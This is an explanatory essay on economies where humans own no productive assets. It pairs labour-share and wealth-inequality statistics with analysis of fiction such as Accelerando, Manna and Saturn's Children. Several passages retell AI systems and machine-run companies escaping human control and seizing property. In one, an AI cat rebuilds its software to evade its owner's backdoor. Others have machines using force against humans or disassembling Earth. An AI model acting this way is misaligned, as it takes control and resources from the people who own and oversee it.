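# Futures in Which Humans Own No Productive Assets

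## What owning productive assets means, and how people could come to own none

Economists, novelists and artificial intelligence researchers have described economies in which most or all people own nothing that produces an income. A productive asset is anything someone can own that yields income or output, such as a share in a company, a factory, a data centre, a robot, a wheat field or a patent. In the imagined economies these assets still exist, usually in far greater quantity than today, but they belong to a few families, trusts with no end date, companies without human shareholders, AI systems or the state. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), for example, machine-run companies come to own most of the solar system.

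Many people already own no productive assets and live on their wages alone, which they can do as long as someone will pay for their work. Owning nothing becomes a serious problem if wages no longer cover living costs, because then the only people with enough income would be owners and those whom owners or the government choose to support.

### Income from work and income from ownership

A driver who works for a taxi firm earns a wage. The owner of the cab gets what remains of the fares after wages, fuel and repairs, without driving. The share of a country's national income that goes to owners in this way is the capital share. The rest, which people earn by working, is the labour share.

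*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's share of income in rich countries at between 20% and 40% for most of their history. In the United States, labour's share fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to official figures reported by the newsletter Popular Information. The other 47.2% includes the cost of worn-out equipment and some taxes as well as profit. Profits have still grown, and Fortune (2026) reports that corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the same quarter. Gregory Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist Fortune interviewed, thinks the productivity gains behind the divergence largely predate the AI boom.

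How much of this has reached shareholders is disputed. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, calculates that dividends and interest from private firms rose 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while household and government income rose 72%. Companies reinvested most of the growth in profits. This is a fair point about the cash shareholders received but a weaker one about ownership, because reinvested profits still belong to shareholders and add to what they own. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), conceded at Yale in November 2026 that measurement problems account for some of labour's decline, but saw a clear downward trend after allowing for them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*.

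Under full automation, machines can supply every good or service, or a close substitute for it, so production no longer needs human labour. How much this would raise capital's share of income depends on how easily capital replaces labour.

### What an owner has

Someone who owns a farm outright can keep the money from the harvest, decide what to plant, and sell the land or leave it to a daughter. Lawyers think of ownership as a bundle of separate rights because the law can give income, control, and the power to sell or bequeath to different people.

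The rights to control an asset, receive its income and sell it are often divided among different people. In a trust, trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit. They decide what to do with it but may not keep the proceeds, while the beneficiary collects the income and often has no say. A widow with a life interest in her husband's estate draws the income until she dies, and then the capital goes to whomever the will named. Someone with fifty shares in a large company receives dividends and can sell at any time, but has almost no control over the company. The board of a charitable foundation controls its assets but has no personal right to the income or the proceeds of a sale.

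Owning nothing comes in degrees. A citizen of a country where the state owns every factory might receive a generous monthly payment and vote on how the factories are run, yet have no share to sell or leave to anyone. A billionaire who lets an AI system make every investment decision legally has the rights to income, control and transfer, but how much of that control is real is an open question.

An owner-occupied house is a borderline case of a productive asset. It provides shelter, and its owner can sell it or borrow against it. But it produces nothing that other people buy, and its owner cannot earn income from it without moving out or renting out rooms.

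### Who holds title, and how everyone else lives

The possible end-states differ in who has legal title to the productive assets and in what the people without title live on. Sorting them by these two differences works better than using any label such as "feudalism" or "communism". Who holds title does not determine what everyone else lives on. In 1964 the British economist James Meade sorted ownership regimes in a similar spirit, with tax policy in mind.

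In the first case, a few families own the productive assets. Trammell and Patel think that full automation without heavy taxes on capital would probably leave nearly everything to those who were richest at the changeover, or their heirs, and within that group to those who save most. Humans as a species would still own the economy, but most people would own none of it and would live on whatever work the rich still wanted from them, on charity, or on taxes the families had not avoided.

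Perpetual trusts and foundations are a step further from personal ownership, since nobody living has the right to cash them in. Who gets money to live on then depends on documents signed by people now dead. American law puts some limit on hoarding by requiring foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, but as Trammell and Patel point out, that rule would do little if assets in an automated economy earned many times 5%.

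Companies can also own one another. If company A holds all the shares of company B, and B holds all the shares of A, both have owners, but no human owns either, even indirectly. Someone or something still has to run them, but no person has a claim on their profits, which the companies can only keep or spend on wages, purchases, gifts and taxes. This is the simplest form of a company without human owners.

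An AI system that owned assets would both manage them and keep the returns. It could own them in its own name, if the law allowed that, or through a company that it ran. Humans would live on what the AI systems chose to buy from them or give them, or on taxes, if a human government could still collect any.

The last holder is the state, or a common fund. Trammell and Patel observe that state ownership need not mean central planning in such a world, because AI entrepreneurs could compete with each other while the government owned all the capital and sent people cash. A benefit, which a legislature can cut next year, is very different from a citizen share, which is a claim on a common fund's returns that a person holds by belonging to the community. Neither gives people ownership of assets in the full sense. A person might live very well under either, for as long as the people in charge of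 the fund had reason to keep paying.

### No wages, a vanishing share, or nothing at all

People discussing this future often conflate three claims: that humans will earn no wages, that they will own a vanishing share of all wealth, and that they will own nothing in absolute terms. Each can be true without the others. Retired people with good pensions, for example, earn no wages but own plenty. Trammell and Patel stress that under full automation, as they use the term, production no longer depends on people, but people may still work and may even earn very high absolute wages.

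The second claim misleads most often, because a shrinking share sounds like growing poverty. For example, humans might own 900 of an economy's 1,000 units of productive assets and machine owners the other 100, with every asset returning 10% a year. If the machine owners reinvest their whole return, their holdings grow by 10% a year. If humans spend 70% of their return and reinvest the rest, their holdings grow by 3% a year.

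| Year | Human assets | Machine owners' assets | Human share | Human spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 63 |
| 50 | 3,946 | 11,739 | 25% | 276 |
| 100 | 17,297 | 1,378,061 | 1.2% | 1,211 |

After a century, humans have gone from owning nearly everything to owning about an eightieth of it, but they spend nineteen times as much as at the start. If the population has grown less than nineteenfold, the average person is richer.

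Whether they would feel richer depends on what they want to buy. An income nineteen times as large would buy many more of the goods that factories can produce in greater quantity. It would help much less with things in fixed supply, such as land, sunlight or a particular stretch of coast, because the machine owners could outbid any human for them. Political and military power probably also depends more on relative wealth than on absolute wealth, so humans could live comfortably on the 1.2% share in the table only if the owners of the other 98.8% left them alone.

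Being outgrown never leaves people with no assets, but other things can. Humans may spend their assets. If the humans in the example spent 108 every year against a first-year return of 90, they would run out in the nineteenth year, and with no wages to save from, they could not rebuild what they had. Somebody may take the assets, by force or by a change in the law. Old assets may lose their value because production has moved to kinds that humans never bought. And a person can be born to parents with nothing, in an economy where nobody earns enough to save.

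In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk, puts most weight on the move to new kinds of asset. The argument is that fast technical change keeps creating new forms of capital, ordinary investors cannot buy all of them through an index fund, and AI systems will know better than humans which ones to hold. Kulveit therefore expects the human share to fall to roughly zero, and thinks the descendants of today's rich are the wrong people to worry about. This argument supports the second claim, but it supports the third only if the old assets also become worthless or humans sell them to live.

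### Who owns what today

Wealth is already very unequally distributed. Net worth is everything a household owns minus everything it owes. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of it, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top 0.1% alone held 15%. The table compares those shares with Trammell and Patel's split of public stock, meaning shares that anyone can buy on an exchange.

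| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household net worth, mid-2026 | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1% |

Economists usually summarize a distribution like this with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two randomly chosen households divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if every household has the same amount and close to 1 if one household has everything. Trammell and Patel report a Gini of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The wealth figure means that two random households differ, on average, by one and a half times mean wealth.

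The Gini of 0.75 replaced an earlier figure of 0.83 from a report by the bank UBS that is no longer online. The new figure is probably too low. The four wealth shares in the table give a Gini of 0.75 if every household within a group is equally rich, but wealth varies within each group, which makes the true Gini higher. The same calculation for stock gives 0.90, which is also a minimum.

Later figures show stock ownership slightly less concentrated at the top. Beren puts the richest 1% at about 51% of company shares and mutual funds, and Sherwood News puts the bottom 90% at 12.8%, compared with 7% in the 2023 split. The top 1%'s share has still risen since 1990, when it was 42%. The bottom half's share has barely changed, and was 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026 according to FRED's official data series *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. Meanwhile, stocks grew to a record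 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Companies that do not trade on an exchange are even harder for small savers to buy into, and Trammell and Patel find that their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or have debts larger than their assets. The Federal Reserve's survey of families suggests a smaller share. *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on the 2025 survey, quotes a median net worth of $1,700 for the poorest quarter, down from $3,800 three years before. A positive median means that at least half of that quarter have positive net worth, so at most about one in eight families are at zero or below. The estimates may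 differ because the survey counts cars as wealth. The difference matters little here, because neither a used car nor $1,700 provides an income.

The blog criticizes the central bank for describing wealth inequality as "little changed" when the typical family in the poorest quarter had lost more than half its net worth. Both statements can be correct, because losing $2,100 is ruinous for a family with $3,800 but barely changes a total in which the top 1% own nearly $60 trillion, by Barr's count. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) does report in its summary that a growing subset of families appear to be under financial stress.

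Most of what the poorer half owns would gain little from automation. About half of its wealth is real estate, typically the family home. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house gains almost nothing from automation, because it plays no part in making robots, chips or energy and the future rich will not want it. Such a house also comes with little land, whereas $411,000, the price of the median American house, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If everyone held the same index fund and all income went to capital, the income Gini would rise only to the level of the wealth Gini, about 0.75. That would still exceed the highest national income Gini on record, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the income Gini to rise above 0.75, because so few people own the shares that stand to gain.

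Wealth is distributed worldwide much as it is in the United States. The World Inequality Report 2026 found that the richest tenth of humanity owns 75% of wealth and the poorest half owns 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. The richest people, just under 60,000 of them, have almost €1 billion each on average, according to figures in Bloomberg Government's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The average person in the poorer half has about €6,500, which would bring in €325 a year if invested at 5%.

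## Accelerando: how machine-run companies come to own the solar system

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows one family, the Macxes, through the twenty-first century as self-aware companies take over the economy. The novel consists of nine linked stories, most set about a decade apart, and *Asimov's Science Fiction* published versions of all nine between 2001 and 2004. Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, is the hero of the early stories. His daughter Amber founds a small kingdom in orbit around Jupiter, and her son Sirhan grows up as it fails.

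In the first story of *Accelerando*, people and ordinary companies own nearly everything. By the last, flesh-and-blood humans own nothing of importance in the solar system and cannot live there. They lose their property gradually over several decades, through company law, new technology, debt and finally force.

### Companies that own each other

Manfred has little use for money, because grateful strangers pay for his hotels, flights and clothes. He does have patents, however, and during their divorce his wife Pamela, who works for the US tax authority, has a court freeze his assets. Her lawyer rings him about a company he has never heard of, although he is supposedly a director. He looks it up and finds that its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, each of which owns a third of its shares. Its regulations are written as code in the programming language Python.

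Stross gives Manfred more than 16,000 of these companies. Each has three other companies as directors and is itself a director of three more. A script determines what each company does and what instructions it passes on. Some hold patents, and others only act as directors. Central software files the accounts for all of them. Together they calculate how to allocate resources, as Soviet planners once tried to, and Manfred hopes to sell the network to the Italian Communist Party as a planning system.

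Despite the circular shareholding, ownership of this network of companies can still be traced to Italian pensioners. Manfred sells a controlling interest in the planning tree's root company to a venture capital firm in Maastricht, which the Italian Communist Party's pension trust owns through a shell company.

Manfred also gives the network the rights to a large stock of twentieth-century music. By then it contains 1,048,575 companies, the number of nodes in a twenty-level tree that splits in two at each level. The rights to each song move to a new company about every 50 milliseconds, so a lawyer has little hope of serving papers on the current owner. Large firms already use the same tactic at the start of the novel, where Microsoft's successors swap subsidiaries so quickly that the target of a tax demand no longer exists when the demand arrives.

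Manfred gives Pamela his share of the network's profits as her divorce settlement. On paper she becomes very rich, since the music has a book value of more than a billion dollars. But she has a right only to the profits and no control over the companies, which let anyone who asks copy the music for free.

Gianni Vittoria, a former Italian economics minister and professor of Marxist economics, is happy for companies to need no humans, but warns that if they also direct what humans do, Manfred has "enslaved people to an abstract machine". Manfred is not very worried. He expects humans to be "obsolete as economic units" within a couple of decades and wants to make everybody rich before then. He also sees the network as a legal shield for future AI systems and uploads (software copies of human minds). Amber later mentions that people did use companies this way: "We give our AIs corporations to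 make them legal entities."

### Planets that nobody owned

In Stross's *Accelerando*, machine-run companies come to hold most of the solar system, largely by reaching unowned matter first. By the 2040s a land rush has surrounded the average asteroid with specialised machinery. By the 2050s a consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury, Venus is a cloud of debris, and a swarm of small solar-powered computers circles the sun. Stross blames humanity's displacement on "an attack of self-aware corporations", which arose from the combination of international business law and brain-like computing.

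The planets contain far more raw material than people have ever used, so this expansion shrinks the human share of productive assets even if people on Earth keep everything they own. Jan Kulveit expects new kinds of capital to have a similar effect.

Property on Earth comes under threat later, because billions of people refuse to upload and the machines want more matter to turn into computers. The machines think people make "notoriously poor use" of the planet's silicon and rare elements, and Stross's narrator expects a war.

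Amber and her partner Pierre suspect that the same thing has happened elsewhere. In an alien computer network they meet companies that have outlived their creators and use conscious minds as money. Pierre guesses that young civilisations join the network, borrow to import luxuries, and sell their capital until only the companies remain. He suggests that the companies are a new aristocracy, but Amber compares them to bacteria. She thinks they swarm and trade without purpose, and will "reallocate" anyone who gets in their way.

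### Economics 2.0

At first the machine companies trade through markets, where entrepreneurs find out what works by trial and error and many start-ups fail. Firms can also get stuck with a mediocre method because every small change makes things worse. Economics 2.0 is a set of algorithms for allocating resources that avoids both problems. Firms that adopt it "trade optimally with each other", and each new adopter makes joining more valuable for the next, as with a telephone network. The old markets collapse, and so does capitalism. Under the new system, money measures originality, meaning whatever allows one mind to outmanoeuvre another.

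Amber's kingdom, the Ring Imperium, joins the new system too late. When the old economy falls apart, her husband Sadeq, an Islamic theologian, is still trying to reconcile it with murabaha and mudaraba, the cost-plus sales and profit-sharing partnerships of Islamic finance. The Ring Imperium sells energy drawn from the orbital motion of one of Jupiter's small moons and buys brainpower from outside. After the collapse it can barely afford to attract new minds, and Amber and Sadeq have a child partly to keep up the population.

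The marriage fails and the debts grow. Because the law ties debt to identity, Amber strips away parts of her personality and finally merges into a commune, replacing her own personality with that of its members. Her empty kingdom falls into Jupiter. Pamela explains the ruin less flatteringly, saying that Amber had joined in a speculative bubble that burst.

People who uploaded themselves in the hope of a boom are also disappointed. Sirhan explains that they could run faster than a biological brain and copy themselves onto as many processors as they could get. But they still had human abilities, and past a certain point more of those added little, so their labour became "a permanently deflating commodity".

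Sirhan says that under capitalism, workers with obsolete skills are advised to invest while they are earning and perhaps retrain. Neither works under Economics 2.0, because humans without enhancements cannot even know how to invest in it, and retraining for it is practically impossible.

A person can accept enough enhancement to compete, but Sirhan says the result, though very efficient, is not a conscious human being in any recognisable sense. The additions replace the continuous narrative of a conscious mind with a log of bids and requests between software agents.

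### Debts, bailiffs and a trust fund

Earlier, Amber had sent a copy of herself and several dozen other uploads in a starship the size of a drinks can to investigate an alien signal. The original Amber stayed at home to rule. When the copy returns, about 28 years have passed at home, the original is dead, and the copy learns that she is bankrupt.

The law in the novel makes a copy liable for the debts of her other selves, including dead ones. The rule grew out of a precedent meant to stop people from killing themselves temporarily to escape bankruptcy. Sirhan, whom the returning Amber has never met, is demanding nearly twenty years of child support. The period in which a creditor can collect runs by the debtor's own clock, and less time has passed for Amber because her ship travelled at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The original Amber would have been free of the claim by now,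 but her copy is still liable, and interest builds up by the clocks at home.

Stross doesn't give an interest rate. Over 28 years, a debt of 100 grows to 392 at 5% a year and to about 16,500 at 20%, roughly the rate of economic growth Gianni expected when Manfred visited him. Sirhan's claim is several times the value of the starship, the only thing Amber owns.

Self-directed companies are more dangerous creditors than her son. They have bought the original Amber's business debts and sent bailiffs to extract the private keys from her mind. Sirhan tells her that the bailiffs are themselves "limited liability companies." The bailiffs suspect that the family's robot cat, Aineko, holds the key to hidden accounts, and they threaten to destroy the floating city on Saturn where she is staying unless she gives it up. They may be acting legally. Sirhan explains that nobody out there bothers to break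 the law, because it is easier to buy a ready-made legal system, adjust it and obey it.

An old trust fund rescues Amber from being stranded as software. After decades of inactivity, it sells long-term investments it has held for her return and pays for new bodies for everyone aboard. Amber presumes that her father, Manfred, designed the trust, which has outlasted his own fortune.

Since no human can earn much, family members' options depend heavily on the money older relatives have set aside and the debts they have left unpaid. Pamela pays for Sirhan's education, the trust gives Amber a body, and the original Amber leaves her copy only debts.

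### What happens to the machine economy and to the refugees

Pamela saves the city by giving the bailiffs the wrong cat, whose body contains the Slug. The Slug, an alien passenger from Amber's voyage, is a self-aware financial scam, something like a pyramid scheme that infects Economics 2.0 companies. An explosion kills Pamela and destroys the bailiffs, but the Slug has apparently already entered their network. Aineko forecasts a market bubble and a crash within twelve hours.

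In the next story Economics 2.0 is already going out of date, though humans still use the name for any dealings between machines that they cannot follow. Its participants have to keep changing in an arms race to survive, so the machine companies that displaced humanity have not become a lasting owning class. Newer minds, which humans call the Vile Offspring, control the inner solar system. They are less openly hostile to people than earlier generations of machines but much more alien, and they are preparing to take Earth apart for its material.

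A few million people have moved to Saturn, where cities float beneath enormous balloons. A guide for new arrivals lists food, water, air, power, housing, basic clothing and monster trucks as free. Other things cost money, but most newcomers probably have no skills that anyone will pay for. The guide describes the society as "extremely wealthy" by the standards of the old economy but a "poverty-stricken backwater" next to its neighbours, and its share of the solar system's wealth is negligible.

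The guide also warns newcomers that forming a limited liability company is illegal. It describes signing a contract with an entity that runs Economics 2.0 as legal but stupid, like giving your bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister. Humans do not fully run the city, because its executive is a vastly superior AI that happens to like human company.

Saturn is only a temporary refuge. Amber stands for election there on a promise to build a starship, and warns that people have at most a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to leave. In the final story, the survivors live in places such as a diamond cylinder between the stars, and the solar system is closed to anyone with a body.

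### A grim novel or a fairly happy one?

Stross thinks the story is grim. In a 2013 blog post, he wrote that horrible things happen in the background of what looks like an optimistic novel: most of humanity dies, and competition goes so far that people can no longer take part. Readers can easily miss this because the main characters are witty, well equipped and mostly survive, while the novel describes much of the destruction in short news bulletins between scenes.

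In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (2021), Marszalski, a literary scholar at the University of Wrocław, also reads the novel as a dystopia. Marszalski argues that joining Economics 2.0 is suicidal from an ordinary human point of view, because it requires people to evolve into something else. Marszalski draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 warning that competition could favour minds with no interest in love, play or art until nothing we care about was left. Marszalski takes the Saturn colony to be Stross's suggested answer, which is to accept some enhancements but stay out of the machine economy.

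Staying out of Economics 2.0 is less safe than this reading implies. The people on Saturn stay out and still have to flee, because the Vile Offspring want the matter people live on whether or not those people trade with them. The Vile Offspring plan to recycle Earth to fill a gap in the shells of computers they run on, so raw material is still worth taking even if, as Marszalski also says, energy and computing power are no longer scarce in the novel's later economy.

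A forum post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, is more positive. It is about slow takeoffs, in which AI overtakes humans over years or decades, and specifically those where no single actor ever takes control. Its author finds the novel unrealistically optimistic, but also about as good an outcome as they can coherently imagine for such a world, unless somebody builds a very powerful friendly AI that can put permanent safeguards in place. "Reasonably nice" therefore means nice compared with the alternatives the author considers likely, so Stross could accept every fact in the post and still call the story horrible.

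According to the post, Stross was not trying to promote a political outcome, but he wanted a story that humans could follow. Such a story needs human characters who last until the end, so the Macxes' survival is weak evidence about how many people would survive in a world like theirs.

### Which steps follow from the premises

The collapse in the uploads' pay follows most directly. If workers can copy themselves onto any free processor, an employer never has to pay much more than the cost of running one more copy, and that cost falls as computers improve. Pay would fall this way even if companies were honest and laws were fair.

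Stross assumes the invention of Economics 2.0, describing what it achieves but not how its algorithms work. Once it exists, it would plausibly spread quickly, since each new adopter makes it more useful to the others. But late joiners do not automatically become poor, because they can go on trading with each other as before.

The Ring Imperium suffers because it depends on imports. If it sells 100 units of energy to buy 100 units of thinking, and the price of thinking triples, the same energy buys only 33. Saturn is rich even though it keeps the old economic system, because it has its own machines and raw materials. In the novel, depending on trade with machines does more damage than using an outdated economic system.

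Sirhan's claim that humans cannot invest matters a great deal to the plot, but Stross asserts it without argument. An unaided human in such an economy may well be unable to pick good investments, but a shareholder who understands nothing about a company still receives its dividends. Amber's trust fund is a counterexample within the novel, as its investments survived the end of capitalism and could still pay for dozens of new bodies. We would need economic models to tell whether people could keep a stake by holding a small part of everything.

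The novel suggests one way that passive ownership could fail. Pamela believes she has secretly controlled Aineko for decades through a backdoor in its software. In fact the cat has regularly rebuilt that software with tools it made itself, and it belongs to nobody. People who let an AI manage their investments might be equally mistaken about who controlled those investments.

Amber goes bankrupt because the law lets a copy of a person inherit debts, a rule Stross could have written differently. If each copy counted as a separate person, she would owe nothing. Sirhan applies that reasoning to Pierre, telling him that the Pierre who stayed at home killed himself but the one on the ship is "technically a different person". Many of the new arrivals on Saturn are reconstructions of historical people, whom the Vile Offspring created and then expelled. Oddly, although copies can inherit debts, these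 reconstructions have no claim to the property of the people they remember being.

The loss of consciousness is also an assumption. Amber runs much of her mind on outside processors, splits off temporary copies of herself and merges them back in, and she remains a recognisable person throughout. Stross does not explain when the person disappears in the change from a mind like hers to a log of bids and requests. If awareness made traders slower, competition would favour those without it, which is close to Bostrom's argument. But a novel cannot establish whether trading well requires giving up awareness.

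Companies already buy debts and send bailiffs, but in Accelerando no human owns the companies and nobody is strong enough to restrain them. Even the richest humans would be in danger, because wealth does not protect its owners from someone who can take it by force. Some form of property law has survived, since the bailiffs buy their claims before they threaten anyone. But each company can choose which legal system it obeys, and has no reason to choose one that protects people.

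## Other fiction about the owners of an automated economy

Besides *Accelerando*, fiction about automated economies includes stories in which a few people keep the property, robots own each other after humans have died out, or everyone has a share.

### A few human owners

Marshall Brain's online novella *Manna* begins with a fast-food chain whose management software gives staff orders through headsets, one small task at a time. Nearly every employer of low-paid workers buys similar software, and the systems share records on who is late or slow. A worker fired by one system may never find another job, so people can rarely refuse an order or ask for a raise, and pay settles at the legal minimum. Workers lose their bargaining power while employers still need human labour, and lose their jobs later.

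Then a chip company starts selling a computer-vision module for $8,000, and robots that can see take over jobs in shops, kitchens and building sites. About half of American workers have service jobs like these, and in Brain's story nobody has planned for their lost income. The narrator, Jacob Lewis, keeps his job longer than most because he works in schools, first as a teacher and then as an administrator. When the software finally dismisses him, his bank account is nearly empty and he leases almost everything he uses. Two robots ask whether he has another job, a host or any other means of support. He has none, so he is assigned a room in a welfare dormitory under an ordinance.

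Brain describes the dormitories as windowless brown cubes, 417 feet on each side. Each held 76,800 people until the government began adding bunk beds to double the number. The food is acceptable and the robots are polite, but they turn back anyone who walks too far. Anyone who insists on going farther gets an injection and wakes up in bed.

Jacob grew up in a large house with a swimming pool and earned a professional salary for many years, but he never built up assets that could support him. Ordinary property law, without any confiscation, is enough to leave people like him with nothing once wages stop. They would not stay that way if they could vote to tax the owners, so Brain also assumes that only candidates the rich support can get on the ballot, that cameras and microphones pick up any talk of protest, and that the security forces are robots.

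The twenty-fourth voyage in *Diarios de las estrellas* (1971), the Spanish edition of Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *Star Diaries*, is older and harsher. In the story, first published in 1953, the space traveller Ijon Tichy lands among the Indiots, a people divided into priests, factory owners and workers. An inventor has built machines that need no supervision, the owners have installed them, and the workers have starved beside warehouses full of goods they could not buy. When Tichy asks who got the profits, his host replies that the owners did, since the profits were legally theirs. Tichy suggests that the factories could have belonged to everyone, and the host begs him not to repeat such a criminal heresy.

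Indiot law forbids anyone to compel a citizen to do anything, or even to suggest it if the citizen doesn't want to hear it, so nobody may take the factories from owners who enjoy having them. The host admits that the law lets citizens do what they like with their property but does not explain how they could acquire any.

The governing council tries other remedies. It spends four months debating whether the inventor broke the law, until a fire destroys the minutes and the members forget which side they were on. The owners refuse to give up the machines, which are cheaper and faster than workers. A bill to give workers a fixed part of the profits fails because the chief priest thinks that handouts would degrade their souls. The factories could easily have supported everyone, so his objection harms the workers more than any shortage does.

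Finally the council hands the government to a machine and tells it to create perfect order without compelling anybody. The machine sends out small robots to buy the unsold stock. The robots dress in brocade, smoke tobacco and weep over sad books, and the owners are delighted. The machine then builds a magnificent palace and invites everyone in. It turns those who enter into shiny discs, and its robots lay the discs out in neat patterns across the countryside.

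The full warehouses are the weakest part of Lem's economics. Owners who could not sell bread to workers would have their machines make something else, such as yachts or more machines, and trade with one another. The workers would still starve. The robot shoppers are a better idea, because they show that factories can have paying customers even if no worker can afford anything.

### Robots who own robots

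Stross's 2008 novel *Saturn's Children*, which is unconnected to *Accelerando*, begins two hundred years after the last human died. The narrator, Freya, is a robot built as a concubine for humans. According to SelfAwarePatterns' review of the novel, *After human extinction a robot civilization* (2014), none of the characters are sure what happened to humanity. Stross implies that people left all the work to machines, retreated into private pleasures and stopped having children. On that account, the owners died without heirs, and the robots never had to take anything from them.

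In *Saturn's Children*, the robots are still not free after humans go extinct. According to Crooked Timber's *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…* (2009), a post on an academic blog, they need not obey one another but must obey "persons", and the law counts companies as persons. Robots can own companies, so a robot who controls one can command a robot who doesn't. The robot Freya stays free by owning a company that owns her. *A Posthumanist Reading of Saturn's Children*, a chapter by a literary scholar at Kocaeli University, stresses the resulting division between "aristos" who govern and a working class with slave chips.

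Human lawmakers let companies own things without requiring that a human ultimately own the company, and they never gave robots rights of their own. Each rule is harmless while humans are alive to own the companies, but together they allow slavery once the humans are gone. The chips matter as much as the law, because an aristo with only a legal title would need some other way to make workers obey.

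In the sequel, *Neptune's Brood* (2013), set thousands of years later, the most important legal tie is debt. Making a new person costs money, and the heroine, Krina, starts life owing that cost to the wealthy banker who had her made. New colonies also start in debt, and their settlers owe the starship's backers so much that the best way to pay is to found further colonies that will owe money to them. Payments between stars need confirmation from a bank in another star system, so a payment confirmed by a bank ten light years away takes at least twenty years to clear. The robots have recreated biological humans more than once, but the humans play little part in the economy.

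Debt can keep someone out of the owning class even if she has legal title to everything she uses. If she owes 100 at 5% interest and can pay only 4 a year, her debt grows for as long as she lives, which could be a very long time for a robot with no natural lifespan.

### Shared ownership

In *Manna*, Jacob escapes from the dormitory because his father bought two shares in the company 4GC. Its founder sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to buy factories, mines and 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback. The rest of Australia later joined. Each person can use only one share, so Jacob gives the other to his roommate, Burt.

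Shareholders who move to Australia receive 1,000 credits a week and don't have to work. Housing costs between 100 and 500 credits a week, and an outfit costs about 6. The credits ration limited resources, such as each day's energy, and residents can pool them for large projects. In Brain's story, they fund space elevators this way after millions of people pledge credits for a trip to an orbiting hotel.

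One of the community's nine principles is "Nothing is owned", yet its recruiters tell Jacob that he owns his share of the resources. Both can be true because the company has title to everything, while residents have an equal income and a vote. When residents die, robots recycle their possessions, so they leave no fortune to their children. This arrangement is close to a citizen share, except that somebody had to buy it. Many of the poorest American families own little more than what a share cost, so the price would have excluded many of the people who needed one most.

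Residents also give up their anonymity. The system logs every walk they take, and robots detain and retrain anyone who does harm. Much therefore depends on who controls the robots. In a later chapter of Brain's novella, Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the computer system that residents have connected to their brains. His guide, Linda, says that she is not an engineer, but that the system learns as people do, has a strict moral code and would reject a harmful instruction. Brain gives few other reasons to think that residents' shares would stay equal.

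Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, depict a civilisation of trillions, most of whom live on enormous artificial habitats and starships run by superhuman AIs called Minds. Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes an economy without money, in which machines do the work and people can have almost anything they reasonably want, so nobody lives badly for lack of property.

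Banks attributes this partly to life in space. A ship or habitat can supply itself and move away, so it is hard for a distant ruler or owner to control. The people on board depend on each other, which gives them reason to cooperate. The argument is about bargaining power, and it works only for people who can take their means of production with them, as Jacob in his dormitory could not.

The Culture has hardly any laws. A drone follows anyone who commits murder to make sure they never kill again. Humans vote on some important questions, including whether to go to war, but the Minds run production and could presumably stop providing for people whenever they liked. They continue to provide because they enjoy human company and think it is the right thing to do. Banks gives them this character without explaining how anyone could build machines that would keep it.

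### Sorting the outcomes

| Story | Who owns | What ended wider ownership | How everyone else lives | Rule that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna*, United States | A rich minority | Wages stopped and most people had no savings | In guarded dormitories | Compulsory housing for anyone without support |
| Lem's twenty-fourth voyage | Factory owners | Workers never owned the factories | They starve or become discs | Nobody may compel an owner |
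| *Saturn's Children* | Robot aristos, through companies | Humans died without heirs | As chipped workers | Companies are legal persons but robots are not |
| *Neptune's Brood* | Banks and other creditors | New people and colonies start in debt | By working off what they owe | People owe the cost of their own creation |
| *Manna*, Australia | One company with equal shareholders | The company bought the land and factories | There are no non-owners inside | One usable share per person |
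| The Culture | Nobody, though Minds run production | Life in space made exclusive ownership hard to enforce | Very well | Almost none |

*Four Futures*, by the American writer Peter Frase, appeared as an essay in the magazine *Jacobin* in 2011 and later as a book. Frase assumes that machines do nearly all the work, and sorts futures by whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. He calls abundance with equality communism, scarcity with equality socialism, abundance with hierarchy "rentism", and scarcity with hierarchy "exterminism".

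Rentism depends on intellectual property. Frase imagines that everyone has a machine like the replicator in *Star Trek*, which can make any object from a pattern. If a few companies own the patterns, they can charge a fee for every cup of tea, even though the tea costs almost nothing to make. Patents and copyright help these companies by restricting what other people may do with their own machines. But the companies need customers with money, and hardly anyone has a job. Frase therefore thinks a rentist society might have to pay people an income to keep them buying.

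In exterminism, the rich need neither workers nor customers. Resources are too scarce for everyone to live as the rich do, and the rich come to see the poor as a danger. They wall themselves off and may eventually kill everyone else.

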